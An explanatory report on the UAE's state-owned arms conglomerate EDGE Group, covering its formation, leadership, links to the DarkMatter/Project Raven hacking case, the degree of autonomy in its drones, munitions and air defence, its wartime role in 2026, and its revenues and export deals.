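# EDGE Group: the UAE's state arms maker and its autonomous weapons

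## What is EDGE Group, and who runs it?

EDGE Group is an arms and technology conglomerate based in Abu Dhabi, the capital emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The emirate's government owns it. EDGE makes drones, missiles, guided bombs, armoured vehicles, naval vessels and secure phones, and supplies the UAE armed forces and foreign customers. It employs 19,000 people (AFP, *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions*, Al-Monitor, August 2026) and has more than 35 companies in six divisions, which it calls clusters (Dayanand, *Inside UAE’s February 28 defence response*, 2026). Lower figures of 12,000 employees and 25 companies still circulate, but they date from the group's launch in November 2019.

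EDGE markets many of its products as autonomous. An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. No treaty defines the term, and manufacturers use "autonomous" more loosely, often for a drone that only flies itself along a planned route. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that can circle an area before diving on a target, destroying itself in the attack. It counts as an autonomous weapon only if it picks the target itself.

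Autonomy was part of EDGE's business plan early on. Faisal Al Bannai, then chief executive, told Forrester (2021), in *Dubai Airshow 2021*, that the group would establish a clear position in autonomous systems, electronic warfare (jamming and intercepting signals) and smart weapons. He said it had already announced more than 20 new products and was developing about 40 more.

### Two mergers

In the early 2010s, several state-linked investors each owned part of the Emirati arms industry. On 2 December 2014, three of them put 11 firms into a new holding company, Emirates Defence Industries Company (EDIC). The three were Mubadala (an Abu Dhabi state investment fund), Tawazun Holding (a state investor in arms manufacturing) and Emirates Advanced Investments Group. Mubadala took 60% of EDIC and Tawazun took the other 40%. EDIC's chief executive was Luc Vigneron, a Frenchman who had run the arms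 company Thales.

That merger left other defence firms with Tawazun and Emirates Advanced Investments. On 5 November 2019 Abu Dhabi combined those firms with EDIC to form EDGE. The new group had 25 subsidiaries, more than 12,000 employees and combined revenue of about $5 billion, according to Defense News' *UAE launches Edge conglomerate to address its antiquated military industry* (2019). The subsidiaries included the vehicle maker Nimr, Abu Dhabi Ship Building, the small-arms maker Caracal, the missile maker Halcon and the drone company ADASI. The Tawazun name survives in the Tawazun Council, which handles procurement for the armed forces and is now a separate government body from EDGE, the state's main arms manufacturer.

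Al Bannai said at the launch that the merger was meant to disrupt "an antiquated military industry generally stifled by red tape" and to bring products to market faster and more cheaply. Al Bannai wanted to borrow from commercial technology to counter hybrid warfare, in which an opponent mixes conventional force with cheap drones, hacking and proxy fighters. Al Bannai also told Defense News that the head of each company would report to the head of a cluster, and the cluster heads would report to EDGE's chief executive. EDGE would sign strategic contracts and leave the others to the subsidiaries.

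Ten months later Al Bannai told Helou (2020), in *Top exec of UAE’s Edge talks Israeli cooperation, IDEX preparations*, that the original aim was to streamline the 25 subsidiaries, remove duplication and give them one plan for new products. It is hard to judge from outside how much duplication EDGE has removed. The number of companies has not fallen, partly because EDGE has bought new ones. Defense News named two aircraft maintenance firms, AMMROC and GAL, among the original members in 2019, but both are missing from the later company list on EDGE's website.

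### Foreign suppliers and American refusals

The old industry was criticised for red tape, but the strategic reason for building a new one was the UAE's dependence on foreign arms. Cranny-Evans reported in *UAE combines defence manufacturers into new Edge group* that Al Bannai named defence sovereignty as a key objective at the launch, along with exports of advanced technology and a base of knowledge to live on "after the last barrel of oil". Pieter Wezeman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks the arms trade, took a similar view in December 2020. He said EDGE illustrated how high domestic demand and a wish to rely less on foreign suppliers were driving the growth of arms companies in the Middle East.

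The UAE had particular reason to worry about the United States, its most important supplier. For years Washington refused to sell it armed drones, citing the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 arrangement in which supplier states restrict exports of missiles and drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. In February 2013 the UAE settled for the Predator XP, an unarmed export model, and it went to China for armed Wing Loong drones. Washington loosened its interpretation of the regime only in July 2020.

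On 10 November 2020 the first Trump administration notified Congress of a proposed arms sale to the UAE worth about $23 billion, including up to 50 F-35 stealth fighters and up to 18 armed MQ-9B drones. The UAE signed on 20 January 2021, the day Trump left office. A week later the Biden administration paused the deal for review. It said in April that the deal would go ahead, but the two governments kept arguing over conditions, including safeguards against Chinese access to the aircraft's technology. On 14 December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks, citing technical requirements, limits on how it could operate the jets, and cost.

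EDGE was already a year old when the F-35 package reached Congress, so that dispute cannot explain why Abu Dhabi founded the company. The drone refusals came early enough to have influenced the decision, and the F-35 dispute probably strengthened an existing policy.

It is less clear how far the policy has succeeded. More than 80% of EDGE's systems are made in the UAE, according to a company statement in Al Defaiya's *EDGE Charts Defence Manufacturing Progress at ‘Make It in the Emirates 2026’* (2026). The figure counts systems, so a drone assembled in Abu Dhabi with an imported engine or sensor could presumably count as made in the UAE. The company also mentions a continuing effort to bring "critical capabilities and key subsystems" to the country, which suggests some still come from abroad.

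Rashid (2026), in *Edge Group, the defence conglomerate driving the UAE’s fast-growing arms industry*, describes the UAE as shedding its reliance on Western defence systems. EDGE's current chief executive, Hamad Al Marar, is more cautious. He told Dayanand that no country can be fully self-reliant, but that relying entirely on overseas suppliers is risky when production capacity and delivery times come under pressure. He cares less about where a product is assembled than about keeping the design knowledge needed to change it quickly. In the same interview, he said Europe and the United States were still important partners, along with South Korea and India.

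The UAE government may want more from its defence sector than it has got so far. State-linked defence bodies are under pressure to show concrete results in creating a sovereign arms industry, according to Intelligence Online's *EDGE, Calidus, Generation 5* (October 2026), which describes an ongoing overhaul of the sector.

### The six clusters

EDGE's main manufacturing base is Tawazun Industrial Park, a guarded compound in the desert near Zayed Military City, outside Abu Dhabi. EDGE groups its companies into clusters, which it has renamed and rearranged several times. It launched with five: platforms and systems, missiles and weapons, cyber defence, electronic warfare and intelligence, and mission support. In September 2026, Dayanand listed six: Platforms & Systems, Missiles & Weapons, Advanced Sensing, Secure Intelligence Systems, Technologies & Industrialisation, and Homeland Security.

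EDGE's *Entities by Cluster*, an older company list, shows who belongs where in the clusters whose names have stayed the same:

- **Platforms & Systems** includes ADASI, which buys, adapts and maintains unmanned systems for air, land and sea, and NIMR, which makes wheeled military vehicles.
- **Missiles & Weapons** includes HALCON, a maker of precision-guided missiles, and AL TARIQ, which converts unguided bombs into guided ones.
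- **Homeland Security** has ETIMAD, which sells technology for protecting borders and infrastructure.

The members of the other three clusters are harder to identify. Technologies & Industrialisation most closely matches an older research cluster, Technology & Innovation, which included ADVANCED CONCEPTS, a unit that designs new technologies. The names of the other two, Advanced Sensing and Secure Intelligence Systems, are newer than the list. Their most likely members are the companies EDGE used to group under Space & Cyber Technologies, such as the satellite firm FADA and the secure-communications firm KATIM, but it is unclear which of the two clusters each company now belongs to.

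### From Al Bannai to Al Marar

In 1997 Al Bannai founded Axiom Telecom, which became one of the largest mobile phone distributors in the Middle East, and he later started the cybersecurity company DarkMatter. He led EDGE as chief executive and managing director from its launch until 31 January 2022, when he became chairman. Mansour AlMulla, until then chief investment officer of the Abu Dhabi state holding company ADQ, succeeded him as chief executive. In January 2024 EDGE appointed Hamad Al Marar, who had run its missiles and weapons cluster, to succeed AlMulla. Al Bannai is still chairman.

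The ruling family has authority over the company. Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan led the launch ceremony in 2019 as crown prince of Abu Dhabi and deputy commander of the armed forces. He has been ruler of Abu Dhabi and president of the UAE since 2022, which makes him head of the government that owns EDGE and supreme commander of the forces that buy from it. In May 2026 he received an EDGE delegation and praised the group's technology and foreign partnerships, according to Mohamed bin Zayed's *UAE President receives EDGE Group delegation* (2026). Al Bannai has been the president's adviser on strategic research and advanced technology, with the rank of minister, since April 2024.

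Al Bannai also runs the Advanced Technology Research Council, the Abu Dhabi government body that sets research priorities and funds laboratories. He has been its secretary general since its creation in 2020. The council's applied research arm, the Technology Innovation Institute, became known abroad for Falcon, a family of large language models that it built and releases for others to download.

There is no public evidence that EDGE's weapons use Falcon, although the same man heads the arms maker and the research council. AI71, the company Al Bannai launched in November 2023 to sell products based on Falcon, names health care, education, law, government and finance as its markets. A language model is also an odd choice for recognising targets in camera or radar images, the most important task in an autonomous weapon, though it could help an operator plan a mission or query data. Because the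 models are open to download, EDGE could use them without announcing it. The institute's work on robotics, autonomous systems and secure communications is closer to what EDGE sells, and EDGE seems more likely to receive technology from that work than from Falcon.

### DarkMatter and Project Raven

The most contested part of Al Bannai's record predates EDGE and involves DarkMatter, a private UAE company that sold cyber services to the government. In January 2019 Reuters revealed Project Raven, a secret unit in which former American intelligence staff helped the UAE spy on its enemies. Its hackers used a tool called Karma to break into the iPhones of activists who had criticised the UAE's human rights record, according to a later Reuters report published by Fox Business as *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*.

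American government papers have since confirmed much of the outline. The fullest is the US State Department's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023) to Marc Baier, one of the unit's managers. The work began at CyberPoint, an American contractor that served the UAE government under US export licences. In late 2015 and early 2016 the UAE moved its contracts to DarkMatter, a competitor. DarkMatter lacked the skill to break into other people's networks, so it hired CyberPoint's American managers by offering them better pay. They continued the work in the same building, at the same terminals, but without a licence, although CyberPoint had warned Baier that he would need one.

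According to the US State Department, the group gave the UAE access to data from thousands of targets around the world. Baier built "zero-click" systems, which could break into tens of millions of devices without their owners tapping on anything.

On 14 September 2021 Baier and two colleagues, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, reached a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Justice Department. They agreed to pay a combined $1.685 million, cooperate with the FBI and give up their security clearances. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men complied. The three did not dispute the alleged facts, according to the Associated Press account in SecurityWeek's *3 Former US Officials Charged in UAE Hacking Scheme*. The charges did not name the companies, but Lori Stroud, a former National Security Agency employee who had worked in the unit and became a whistleblower,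 identified them as CyberPoint and DarkMatter. The State Department's letter also names both.

In 2018, Al Bannai, as DarkMatter's founder and chief executive, told the Associated Press that the company took no part in hacking, though he acknowledged its close business ties to the Emirati government and its hiring of former CIA and NSA analysts. The facts that Baier later accepted under oath contradict his denial about the company, but what Al Bannai himself knew or ordered is a separate question. The letter to Baier mentions that Baier advised DarkMatter's executives but names none of them, and US prosecutors have announced no charges against Al Bannai. The conduct described in the letter ran until November 2019, the month Al Bannai took charge of EDGE.

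### From DarkMatter to KATIM

EDGE's subsidiary KATIM sells secure communication products to governments and businesses. It was previously called Digital14, an Abu Dhabi company in the same business that merged into EDGE in 2022 and took the name KATIM that October. Press accounts often trace Digital14 back to DarkMatter, but that link is less certain.

The evidence for the first half is weaker. DarkMatter sold a secure phone under the Katim name in the late 2010s, before Digital14 used the brand, so at least one product line seems to have passed from DarkMatter to Digital14. This does not show that the hacking unit, its tools or its staff moved too. DarkMatter was not among the subsidiaries that Defense News listed at EDGE's launch, and the State Department's letter to Baier mentions neither Digital14 nor KATIM. SecurityWeek describes only one move of staff, in which some DarkMatter employees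 went to G42, an Abu Dhabi artificial intelligence company outside EDGE.

Three other subsidiaries work in related fields, and EDGE tells the public little about any of them. SIGN4L and BEACON RED have been part of the group since it was founded in 2019. SIGN4L provides electronic warfare services for national security, and BEACON RED trains the UAE's national security establishment. ORYXLABS, an Abu Dhabi cybersecurity firm that EDGE bought in July 2023, helps organisations monitor and protect their networks. The executive Waleid Al Mesmari has overseen both KATIM and BEACON RED. He came to EDGE from a government cybersecurity post, according to *Waleid Al Mesmari*, a profile on Khalifa University's website. None of this connects the three companies to Project Raven.

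### Engineers from abroad, recruits at home

EDGE's workforce has grown by more than half since its launch, from 12,000 employees in 2019 to 19,000 in 2026. Some of the increase came from buying other firms, so it overstates how many people the group has hired itself. *EDGE Group*, a company profile by Army Technology, gives an undated figure of 17,900.

Only about one in ten residents of the UAE is a citizen, too few to staff an arms industry of this size. EDGE said at its launch that it would look for experts around the world, and AIN's *Edge Consolidates 25 UAE Defense Companies* (2019) described the UAE as keen to buy in international expertise generally. This is awkward for a country that wants defence sovereignty, because foreign engineers can leave and their home governments can restrict their work. In the Project Raven case, an extreme example of such restrictions, US law treated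 the work of Americans in Abu Dhabi as an export that needed a licence.

The government therefore considers recruiting Emiratis one of EDGE's duties. When the president met the company's delegation in May 2026, he highlighted its role in building a base of Emirati talent, though the official notice does not include the number of Emiratis EDGE employs. Within three months of its launch, EDGE began recruiting at Tawdheef, a careers fair for UAE nationals. That winter it also sponsored an international robotics competition that Khalifa University organised. Al Bannai joined the university's board of trustees in April 2020.

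The university is also to house a research centre under an agreement between the Tawazun Council and Lockheed Martin, the American arms company. The centre will train UAE nationals to design chiplets, small pieces of silicon that manufacturers combine into a single processor. Saif Al Dahbashi, who heads EDGE's missiles and weapons cluster, welcomed the plan as a decisive step.

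## Which EDGE weapons are autonomous, and what can they do without an operator?

Most of EDGE's drones can fly themselves, and some can coordinate with one another. According to EDGE, people still choose the targets in most cases. The most likely exceptions are its air defence system and a few weapons with sensors that recognise or track targets. The air defence system may have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot, and EDGE has published little about how the sensors on the other weapons work.

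The word "autonomous" can refer to any of five functions:

- navigation: flying or driving to a place without a person steering
- coordination: sharing data and dividing tasks among several drones, which makes them a swarm
- target recognition: identifying an object in a camera or radar image, for example as a tank
- target selection: choosing which object to attack
- the decision to strike: starting the attack

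A weapon that carries out the last two by itself meets the definition of an autonomous weapon that the US government has used since 2012, according to Enemark's *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to a British parliamentary inquiry.

EDGE often uses "autonomous" to describe navigation alone. In a product list from July, EDGE (2024) describes the flight control of RASH-2M, a kit that turns a mortar shell into a gliding bomb, as "fully autonomous". The same entry lists its targeting as "fixed coordinates / target of opportunity". A person chooses the fixed coordinates in advance, but the entry does not specify who would choose a target of opportunity.

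### Weapons that steer themselves to a fixed target

EDGE sells its long-range loitering munitions, the Shadow 25 and Shadow 50, for use against fixed targets. The Shadow 25 has a jet engine, cruises at 400 km/h and carries 25 kg for up to an hour, according to EDGE's brochure *SHADOW 25* (2023). The Shadow 50 is slower, at 167 km/h, but carries up to 50 kg and can fly for nine hours, according to EDGE's *SHADOW 50-P* (2023). Both brochures give a range of 295 km, but the 2024 product list gives 250 km.

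The data links of both weapons reach only 100 km. Beyond that, an operator on the ground could not watch the video or call off the attack unless another aircraft relayed the signal. The munition has to navigate autonomously, using satellite positioning and its camera, but someone picked the target before launch. EDGE also lists "optical attack guidance" without explaining whether the camera only corrects the final aim or can also find a target. Newer versions have the same role. Defence Industry Europe's *EDGE Group advances mobile SHADOW 25 loitering munition for rapid precision strikes* describes a Shadow 25 that crews can fire from a mobile canister, still against fixed targets.

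EDGE's guided bombs, Al Tariq and Desert Sting, have even less autonomy, and neither chooses what to attack. The Al Tariq kit gives standard aircraft bombs a range of 45 km, or 120 km with wings. Desert Sting is a family of small glide bombs that includes the 23 kg DS-16, with a range of 15 km, and the 47 kg DS-25, with a range of 24 km. Both families can steer by satellite to coordinates, with half the bombs landing within 10 metres. A laser seeker reduces the error to 3 metres, but someone has to point a laser at the target. Al Tariq can also carry an infrared seeker, which EDGE presents as a way to improve accuracy.

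EDGE also makes two larger uncrewed aircraft. Reach-S, a 640 kg armed drone, carries up to 120 kg and stays in the air for 24 hours. EDGE calls it capable of "autonomous flight operations", which covers only navigation. Garmoosha (also spelled Garmousha) is a helicopter that carries about 150 kg over 150 km, and EDGE's catalogue entry lists no weapons for it.

### Weapons that may recognise a target

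The RW-24 is an older loitering munition with a range of 280 km and an 8 kg payload. In a catalogue from about 2021, EDGE says the RW-24 has "autonomous ground strike capabilities against various types of targets", a stronger claim than it makes for the Shadows. At the IDEX arms fair in 2021, EDGE added the RW-24 Seeker, whose automatic thermal seeker lets it hit moving targets and work without GPS, according to Al Defaiya's *EDGE Unveils First UAE-Made Family of Smart Loitering Munitions* (2021).

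EDGE's description of the RW-24 Seeker leaves unclear whether the weapon is autonomous, because it fits two kinds of automatic seeker. In the first, an operator marks a vehicle on a screen and the seeker keeps it in view during the dive. In the second, the only one that would make the RW-24 autonomous, the seeker searches an area and attacks whatever matches a stored heat pattern. The weapon may no longer be on sale, since the 2024 product list does not include it among the loitering munitions.

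The QX drones are smaller and take off vertically. Infantry can carry the 3 kg QX-1 in a backpack. The QX-2 can drop a guided weapon or dive with its own warhead. The QX-3 and QX-4 carry several small munitions, so they can attack without destroying themselves. The drones send back video, which suggests an operator finds the target on a screen, but EDGE does not specify who selects it.

EDGE is clearer about the operator's role in the Hunter family. According to its 2024 product list, five Hunter models fly themselves to an area and search there until a remote pilot designates the target and starts the attack. EDGE calls this "man-in-the-loop" control. Of these models, the Hunter 2-SJ searches for radio jammers and the Hunter N is for use against ships.

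These are EDGE's published figures. Payload includes the warhead.

| Munition | Range | Endurance | Payload | Who or what finds the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow 25 | 250–295 km | 1 hour | 25 kg | Fixed target, chosen beforehand |
| Shadow 50 | 250–295 km | 9 hours | 50 kg | Fixed target, chosen beforehand |
| RW-24 | 280 km | Under 2 hours | 8 kg; 13 kg in later variants | Unclear; one variant has an automatic seeker |
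| QX-1 | 10 km | 20 minutes | 0.5 kg | Probably an operator, by video |
| QX-2 | 20 km | 30 minutes | 2.5 kg | Probably an operator, by video |
| QX-3 | 40 km | 40 minutes | 6 kg | Probably an operator, by video |
| QX-4 | 40 km | 90 minutes | 5 kg | Probably an operator, by video |
| Hunter N | 30 km | 12 minutes | 0.5 kg | Remote pilot designates it |
| Hunter 2-S | 50 km | 45 minutes | 2 kg | Remote pilot designates it |
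| Hunter 2-SJ | Not given | 45 minutes | 2 kg | Remote pilot designates it |
| Hunter 5 | 100 km | 150 minutes | 5 kg | Remote pilot designates it |
| Hunter 10 | 100 km | 150 minutes | 10 kg | Remote pilot designates it |

### The Hunter 2-S swarm, from launch to strike

The Hunter 2-S, a drone swarm, is the EDGE weapon with the most explicit claims about AI. Halcon, EDGE's missile maker, unveiled it in February 2022 at UMEX, an exhibition of unmanned systems in Abu Dhabi. Saeed Al Mansoori, then Halcon's chief executive, described how the swarm attacks in Breaking Defense's *Swarming drones in Abu Dhabi* (2022). Once the target is identified, he said, "a decision is made among the swarm" about how many drones to send, "like two or four or five", and they start diving.

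The current product page, EDGE's *HUNTER 2-S*, gives a remote pilot the two most important steps. Together the two accounts cover most of an attack:

| Step | Machine or operator? | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Launch from tubes on a vehicle | Not stated | – |
| Flight to the target area | Machine | EDGE's product page |
| Keeping formation and sharing data | Machine | EDGE's brochures |
| Searching the area | Machine | EDGE's product page |
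| Identifying a possible target | Not stated | – |
| Designating the target | Operator | EDGE's product page |
| Choosing how many drones attack | Machine | Al Mansoori |
| Starting the attack | Operator | EDGE's product page |
| Diving on the target | Machine | Al Mansoori |
| Calling off the attack during the dive | Not stated | – |

Al Mansoori and the product page both use the phrase "once the target is identified" without mentioning who or what identifies it, and this is the most important gap in their descriptions. If the pilot studies the video and finds a tank, the software is mainly a flying aid. If the software marks an object as a tank and the pilot has a few seconds to confirm, the pilot's choice depends heavily on the software being right. EDGE could accurately describe either arrangement as man-in-the-loop.

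It is also unclear whether the pilot approves the attack before or after the swarm determines how many drones will attack. Five drones together carry up to 10 kg of payload and two carry up to 4 kg, so the number used could affect the danger to people nearby.

Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, assessed the swarm from limited public information in the Lieber Institute's *Hunter 2-S Swarming Attack Drones* (2022). He understood it as a weapon that strikes a target a person has selected, with AI taking over part of the planning during the attack. He thought it would be used against aircraft and armoured vehicles, which made it easier to justify legally and ethically. He also asked whether the drones would break off if the camera image did not match the chosen target, or if civilians appeared nearby.

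Later information weakens Nasu's view that the Hunter 2-S is mainly for destroying equipment. EDGE's brochure *HUNTER 2-S* (October 2022) lists a 2 kg fragmentation warhead, which scatters metal pieces and is effective against people. Army Technology says the drone can strike "soft targets", a term that usually covers troops and unarmoured equipment.

EDGE has also changed how it describes the Hunter 2-S. The 2022 and 2023 brochures promote AI and swarming and do not mention a pilot. The 2024 product list says the weapon has a remote pilot and does not mention AI or swarming. Either the weapon itself changed or only the description did.

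In February 2023 the UAE armed forces ordered Hunter 2-S, 5 and 10 munitions from Halcon in a contract worth AED 1.1 billion (about $300 million). EDGE said in an announcement carried by Zawya that the deal included the first UAE-made defence product to integrate advanced AI. Janes (2023) also reported orders that week of AED 1.33 billion for Shadow munitions, AED 4.7 billion for Desert Sting 25 bombs and AED 2.14 billion for Thunder bomb guidance kits. Almost three-quarters of the combined value of these orders was for guided bombs that do not choose targets.

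### Armed ground robots

EDGE gained its best-known ground robot, the THeMIS, when it bought a majority stake in the Estonian company Milrem Robotics in February 2023. The THeMIS is a tracked vehicle about the size of a small car, with a top speed of 20 km/h. It can carry supplies, sensors or weapons.

ASDNews' *Milrem Robotics Presents a New Combat UGV* (2023) describes a version with a turret from the Italian company Leonardo, armed with a machine gun or an automatic grenade launcher. AI helps the turret find and recognise targets and rank them by priority. Milrem's stated policy is to keep a human in control of any decision to use force, but the ranking could influence that decision, especially if the operator is under fire and inclined to accept the first suggestion.

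EDGE's 2024 product list promotes the armed THeMIS as a way to "identify and engage known or perceived threats prior to human intervention". This probably doesn't contradict Milrem's policy, because "human intervention" more likely means the arrival of troops than an operator's permission to fire. The rest of the entry is about sending robots ahead of soldiers to draw enemy fire. The entry also gives a control range of 10 km, which implies a remote operator.

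In September 2023 Milrem announced that it had fitted its THeMIS robot with Hunter 2-S munitions. The robot could carry the swarm closer to the enemy before launch, but this would not by itself change who selects the target.

EDGE's other armed robots look more like remote-controlled weapons. Its Armed Robotic Vehicle is a NIMR patrol vehicle with a 12.7 mm gun, an autopilot and separate remote controls for driving and shooting. The small Scorpio-M carries a 9 mm pistol.

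### Air defence, where automatic fire is most likely

Air defence leaves much less time for a person to decide. SkyKnight is a short-range system that fires missiles at aircraft, drones, cruise missiles, rockets and mortar shells, and works with up to four rapid-fire guns. EDGE says its range against rockets and shells is 4 km. A rocket travelling at 300 metres per second would cover that distance in about 13 seconds.

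Each SkyKnight launcher holds 60 missiles and can fire five a second, and the system can have up to 80 missiles in the air at once. A person could hardly assign each missile a target by hand at that rate. An operator could instead approve a whole group of targets, or switch on an automatic mode and stop it if something went wrong. EDGE does not say in its product list which method SkyKnight uses. In automatic mode it would meet the broad definition of an autonomous weapon, though its usual targets would be incoming munitions and drones. The main danger to people would be firing on a crewed aircraft by mistake.

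Most of EDGE's other counter-drone products are jammers. NAVCONTROL sends false or disruptive satellite signals to push a drone off course, and D-PROTECT can also cut the drone's link to its pilot. EDGE has agreed to buy a stake in ThirdEye Systems, an Israeli maker of drone-detection cameras. EDGE's subsidiary International Golden Group signed a memorandum with Japan's Terra Drone on interceptor drones in July 2026, according to sUAS News' *Terra Drone Signs MoU with IGG, Part of UAE Defence Prime EDGE* (2026). The memorandum is only an agreement to work together, but a fast interceptor could similarly pressure an operator to let software decide.

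### Claims made at arms fairs

Much of what the public knows about these weapons comes from two Abu Dhabi exhibitions, IDEX for general defence and UMEX for unmanned systems. EDGE is an official partner of both. EDGE announced on Zawya (2025) that it would show more than 200 products and services at IDEX 2025, twice as many as two years earlier. Display models and brochures show what a company wants to sell, which may be well ahead of what it can deliver.

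EDGE displayed a model of the Hunter 5 in November 2021 and won an order for it in February 2023, but the prototype did not make its first test flight until November 2023. Binnie's *Edge unveils Hunter 5 loitering munition prototype in test video* noted that the prototype had fixed wheels and wings that did not fold, unlike the version in EDGE's promotional image. The test video gave an endurance of 150 minutes, while the brochure gave 180.

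Published figures for the Hunter 2-S have also shifted. In 2022 the drone weighed 8 kg, had a 10 km radio link and flew for 30 minutes, and a truck could launch 21 of them in 60 seconds. A few months later, EDGE's brochure *HUNTER 2-S* (2023) listed a weight of up to 13 kg, a 50 km link, 45 minutes of flight and a launch rate of 64 drones in five minutes. The wingspan grew from 1.44 to 2.2 metres, so this was practically a new aircraft under the old name. The catalogue from about 2021 listed the Shadow 50's endurance as 40 minutes, and by 2023 the figure was nine hours.

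Changes like these are normal while a weapon is in development, but they mean that a published specification may be out of date. Range and endurance are easier to check than target recognition. Judging whether a swarm can recognise a tank, and how often it mistakes a lorry for one, would require trial results, which EDGE has not published for the Hunter 2-S.

### The 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by striking the UAE and other Gulf states. By 8 April the UAE had engaged 537 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,256 drones, according to defence ministry figures in Shephard's *Eurosatory 2026* (2026). Al-Monitor reported that nearly 3,000 missiles and drones targeted the country over six months.

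Chief executive Hamad Al Marar told Dayanand that within 48 hours EDGE had deployed "all our systems on the shore border" and "geofenced" the UAE, using its own equipment and that of allies. A geofence is normally a virtual boundary, but he seems to have meant a line of sensors and defences along the coast. According to Rashid, teams at EDGE's main manufacturing site worked in three shifts and some employees slept on the factory floor.

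Khaled Al Zaabi, who heads EDGE's platforms and systems cluster, told AFP that the company had "only a handful" of battle-proven products before the war and now had "a lot", which he called the "absolute selling point" for customers. EDGE had already described Al Tariq and THeMIS as mission-proven in 2025, so they were probably among that handful.

The official figures are little help in checking Al Zaabi's claim because they count the threats that UAE forces engaged without breaking them down by weapon, and EDGE's equipment was only part of the defence. The UAE also has American THAAD and Patriot interceptors and South Korean Cheongung missiles, which are built to stop ballistic missiles. EDGE does not list ballistic missiles among the threats SkyKnight counters. EDGE's contribution was more likely against drones, but neither Al Marar nor Al Zaabi credited a named product with a particular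 interception in their statements. To a buyer, "battle proven" could mean anything from shooting down a drone to working for months in a combat zone without breaking.

There is no public record of an EDGE weapon selecting and attacking people by itself. The best-known suspected case of any weapon doing this involves a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, in Libya in 2020. The philosopher Seumas Miller cites a 2021 UN report to present the incident as an example of such an attack, but the report did not establish that the drone chose its targets or killed anyone. A similar attack by an EDGE weapon would be hard to prove from wreckage alone, because a munition looks the same afterwards whether an operator or its software chose the target. Investigators would need its settings and flight records, which the armed forces that fired it would normally keep secret.

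## Who buys from EDGE, and what do foreign partners supply?

EDGE is state-owned, and its largest known customer at home is the UAE armed forces. EDGE has also won large export contracts since 2023, and AFP reported in August 2026 that exports now bring in most of the group's revenue. Foreign companies supply ship designs, software and sensors for some of its products.

### Revenues and orders

SIPRI ranks companies by arms revenues, meaning their annual sales of military goods and services to military customers. Its December 2020 ranking placed EDGE 22nd, making it the first Middle Eastern company in the top 25. According to Defense.info's *UAE Arms Company as Top 25 Global Arms Exporter* (2021), EDGE had 1.3% of the top 25's combined sales, which works out to about $4.7 billion. The title is misleading because SIPRI counts domestic sales as well as exports.

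SIPRI then left EDGE out for several years because too little data was public. EDGE returned in 37th place for 2024, with arms revenues of $4.66 billion, according to Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues in *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2024*. Arms made up 95% of its $4.9 billion total revenue that year, although EDGE describes itself as an advanced technology group.

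SIPRI's regional totals imply that EDGE earned about $4.5 billion from arms in 2025. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts the arms revenue of nine Middle Eastern companies at $39.0 billion. The three Israeli companies earned almost $20 billion of this, according to NEWSru.co.il's *SIPRI* (2026), and the five Turkish ones earned $14.5 billion, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s arms revenues hit record $14.5B as growth tops Israel, UAE* (2026). That leaves the rest for EDGE, the ninth company. Its revenue would put it below Israel's Rafael, which ranked 33rd with $6.15 billion.

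| Year | EDGE's arms revenues | World rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About $4.7 billion | 22nd |
| 2020–2023 | Not ranked | – |
| 2024 | $4.66 billion | 37th |
| 2025 | About $4.5 billion | Below 33rd |

The drop between 2024 and 2025 may not be real. SIPRI revises its earlier figures every year, and it reported growth of 12% for the Middle Eastern companies it could compare.

EDGE earned no more from arms in 2024 than its member companies did in 2019, and after inflation it earned less. One possible reason is that the aircraft maintenance firms AMMROC and GAL left the group. The 2019 figure may also be rough, since EDGE existed for only the last two months of that year.

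EDGE prefers to publicise orders rather than revenue. It reported $5 billion of orders in 2022, a third of them for export, and announced deals worth $2.9 billion at the IDEX arms fair in 2025. An order becomes revenue only as the company delivers, which can take years for a warship. The $5 billion is therefore compatible with SIPRI's figures, but it is not a year's sales and should not be added to those figures.

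The claim that exports now bring in most of EDGE's revenue is harder to check. Scarazzato and colleagues gave an export share for the Turkish drone maker Baykar (about 95% in 2024) but none for EDGE. The share also depends on whether EDGE counts all international revenue as exports, which would include a European or Brazilian subsidiary's sales to its own government even though nothing leaves the UAE.

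### Orders from the Tawazun Council

The Tawazun Council announces many of its contracts at IDEX, and they can be large compared with EDGE's annual revenue. The four munitions orders of February 2023 totaled AED 9.27 billion (about $2.5 billion), more than half of EDGE's 2024 arms revenue, though the company will have spread the deliveries over several years.

These contracts give EDGE a buyer for weapons that no foreign customer has tried yet. A first order at home pays for a production line, and EDGE can then tell other governments that the UAE's own forces use the product. But the UAE government both owns EDGE and pays for these weapons, so an order from Tawazun is weaker evidence of quality than one from a country that could have bought elsewhere.

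The council also runs an offset programme, which requires foreign suppliers that win large Emirati defence contracts to invest in the country. A joint venture with EDGE is one way to do so, which helps explain why so many arms makers have signed agreements with the group.

### The main export deals

The best-documented exports are warships. In February 2023 EDGE signed a contract worth about €1 billion to supply Angola's navy with corvettes, small warships 71 metres long. In 2025 Kuwait ordered Falaj 3-class missile boats for about $2.45 billion. Abu Dhabi Ship Building, the EDGE subsidiary responsible for both, works from foreign designs. The French shipyard CMN designed the Angolan corvette, and the Falaj 3 is based on a patrol vessel by Singapore's ST Engineering.

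EDGE's largest and least certain deal is an arrangement with Indonesia, announced around the time of the Dubai Airshow in November 2025. It is worth an estimated $7 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Middle East defense industry flexes its muscles with nine firms*. That is well over a year of EDGE's total revenue. The figure is better read as an upper limit until Indonesia places firm orders and pays for them.

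Angola and Kuwait are buying crewed ships, so neither contract is evidence of foreign demand for EDGE's autonomous weapons. The group's ground robots have a longer export record, but their maker, Milrem, was already selling them to European armies before EDGE bought the company.

### Anduril and the Omen drone

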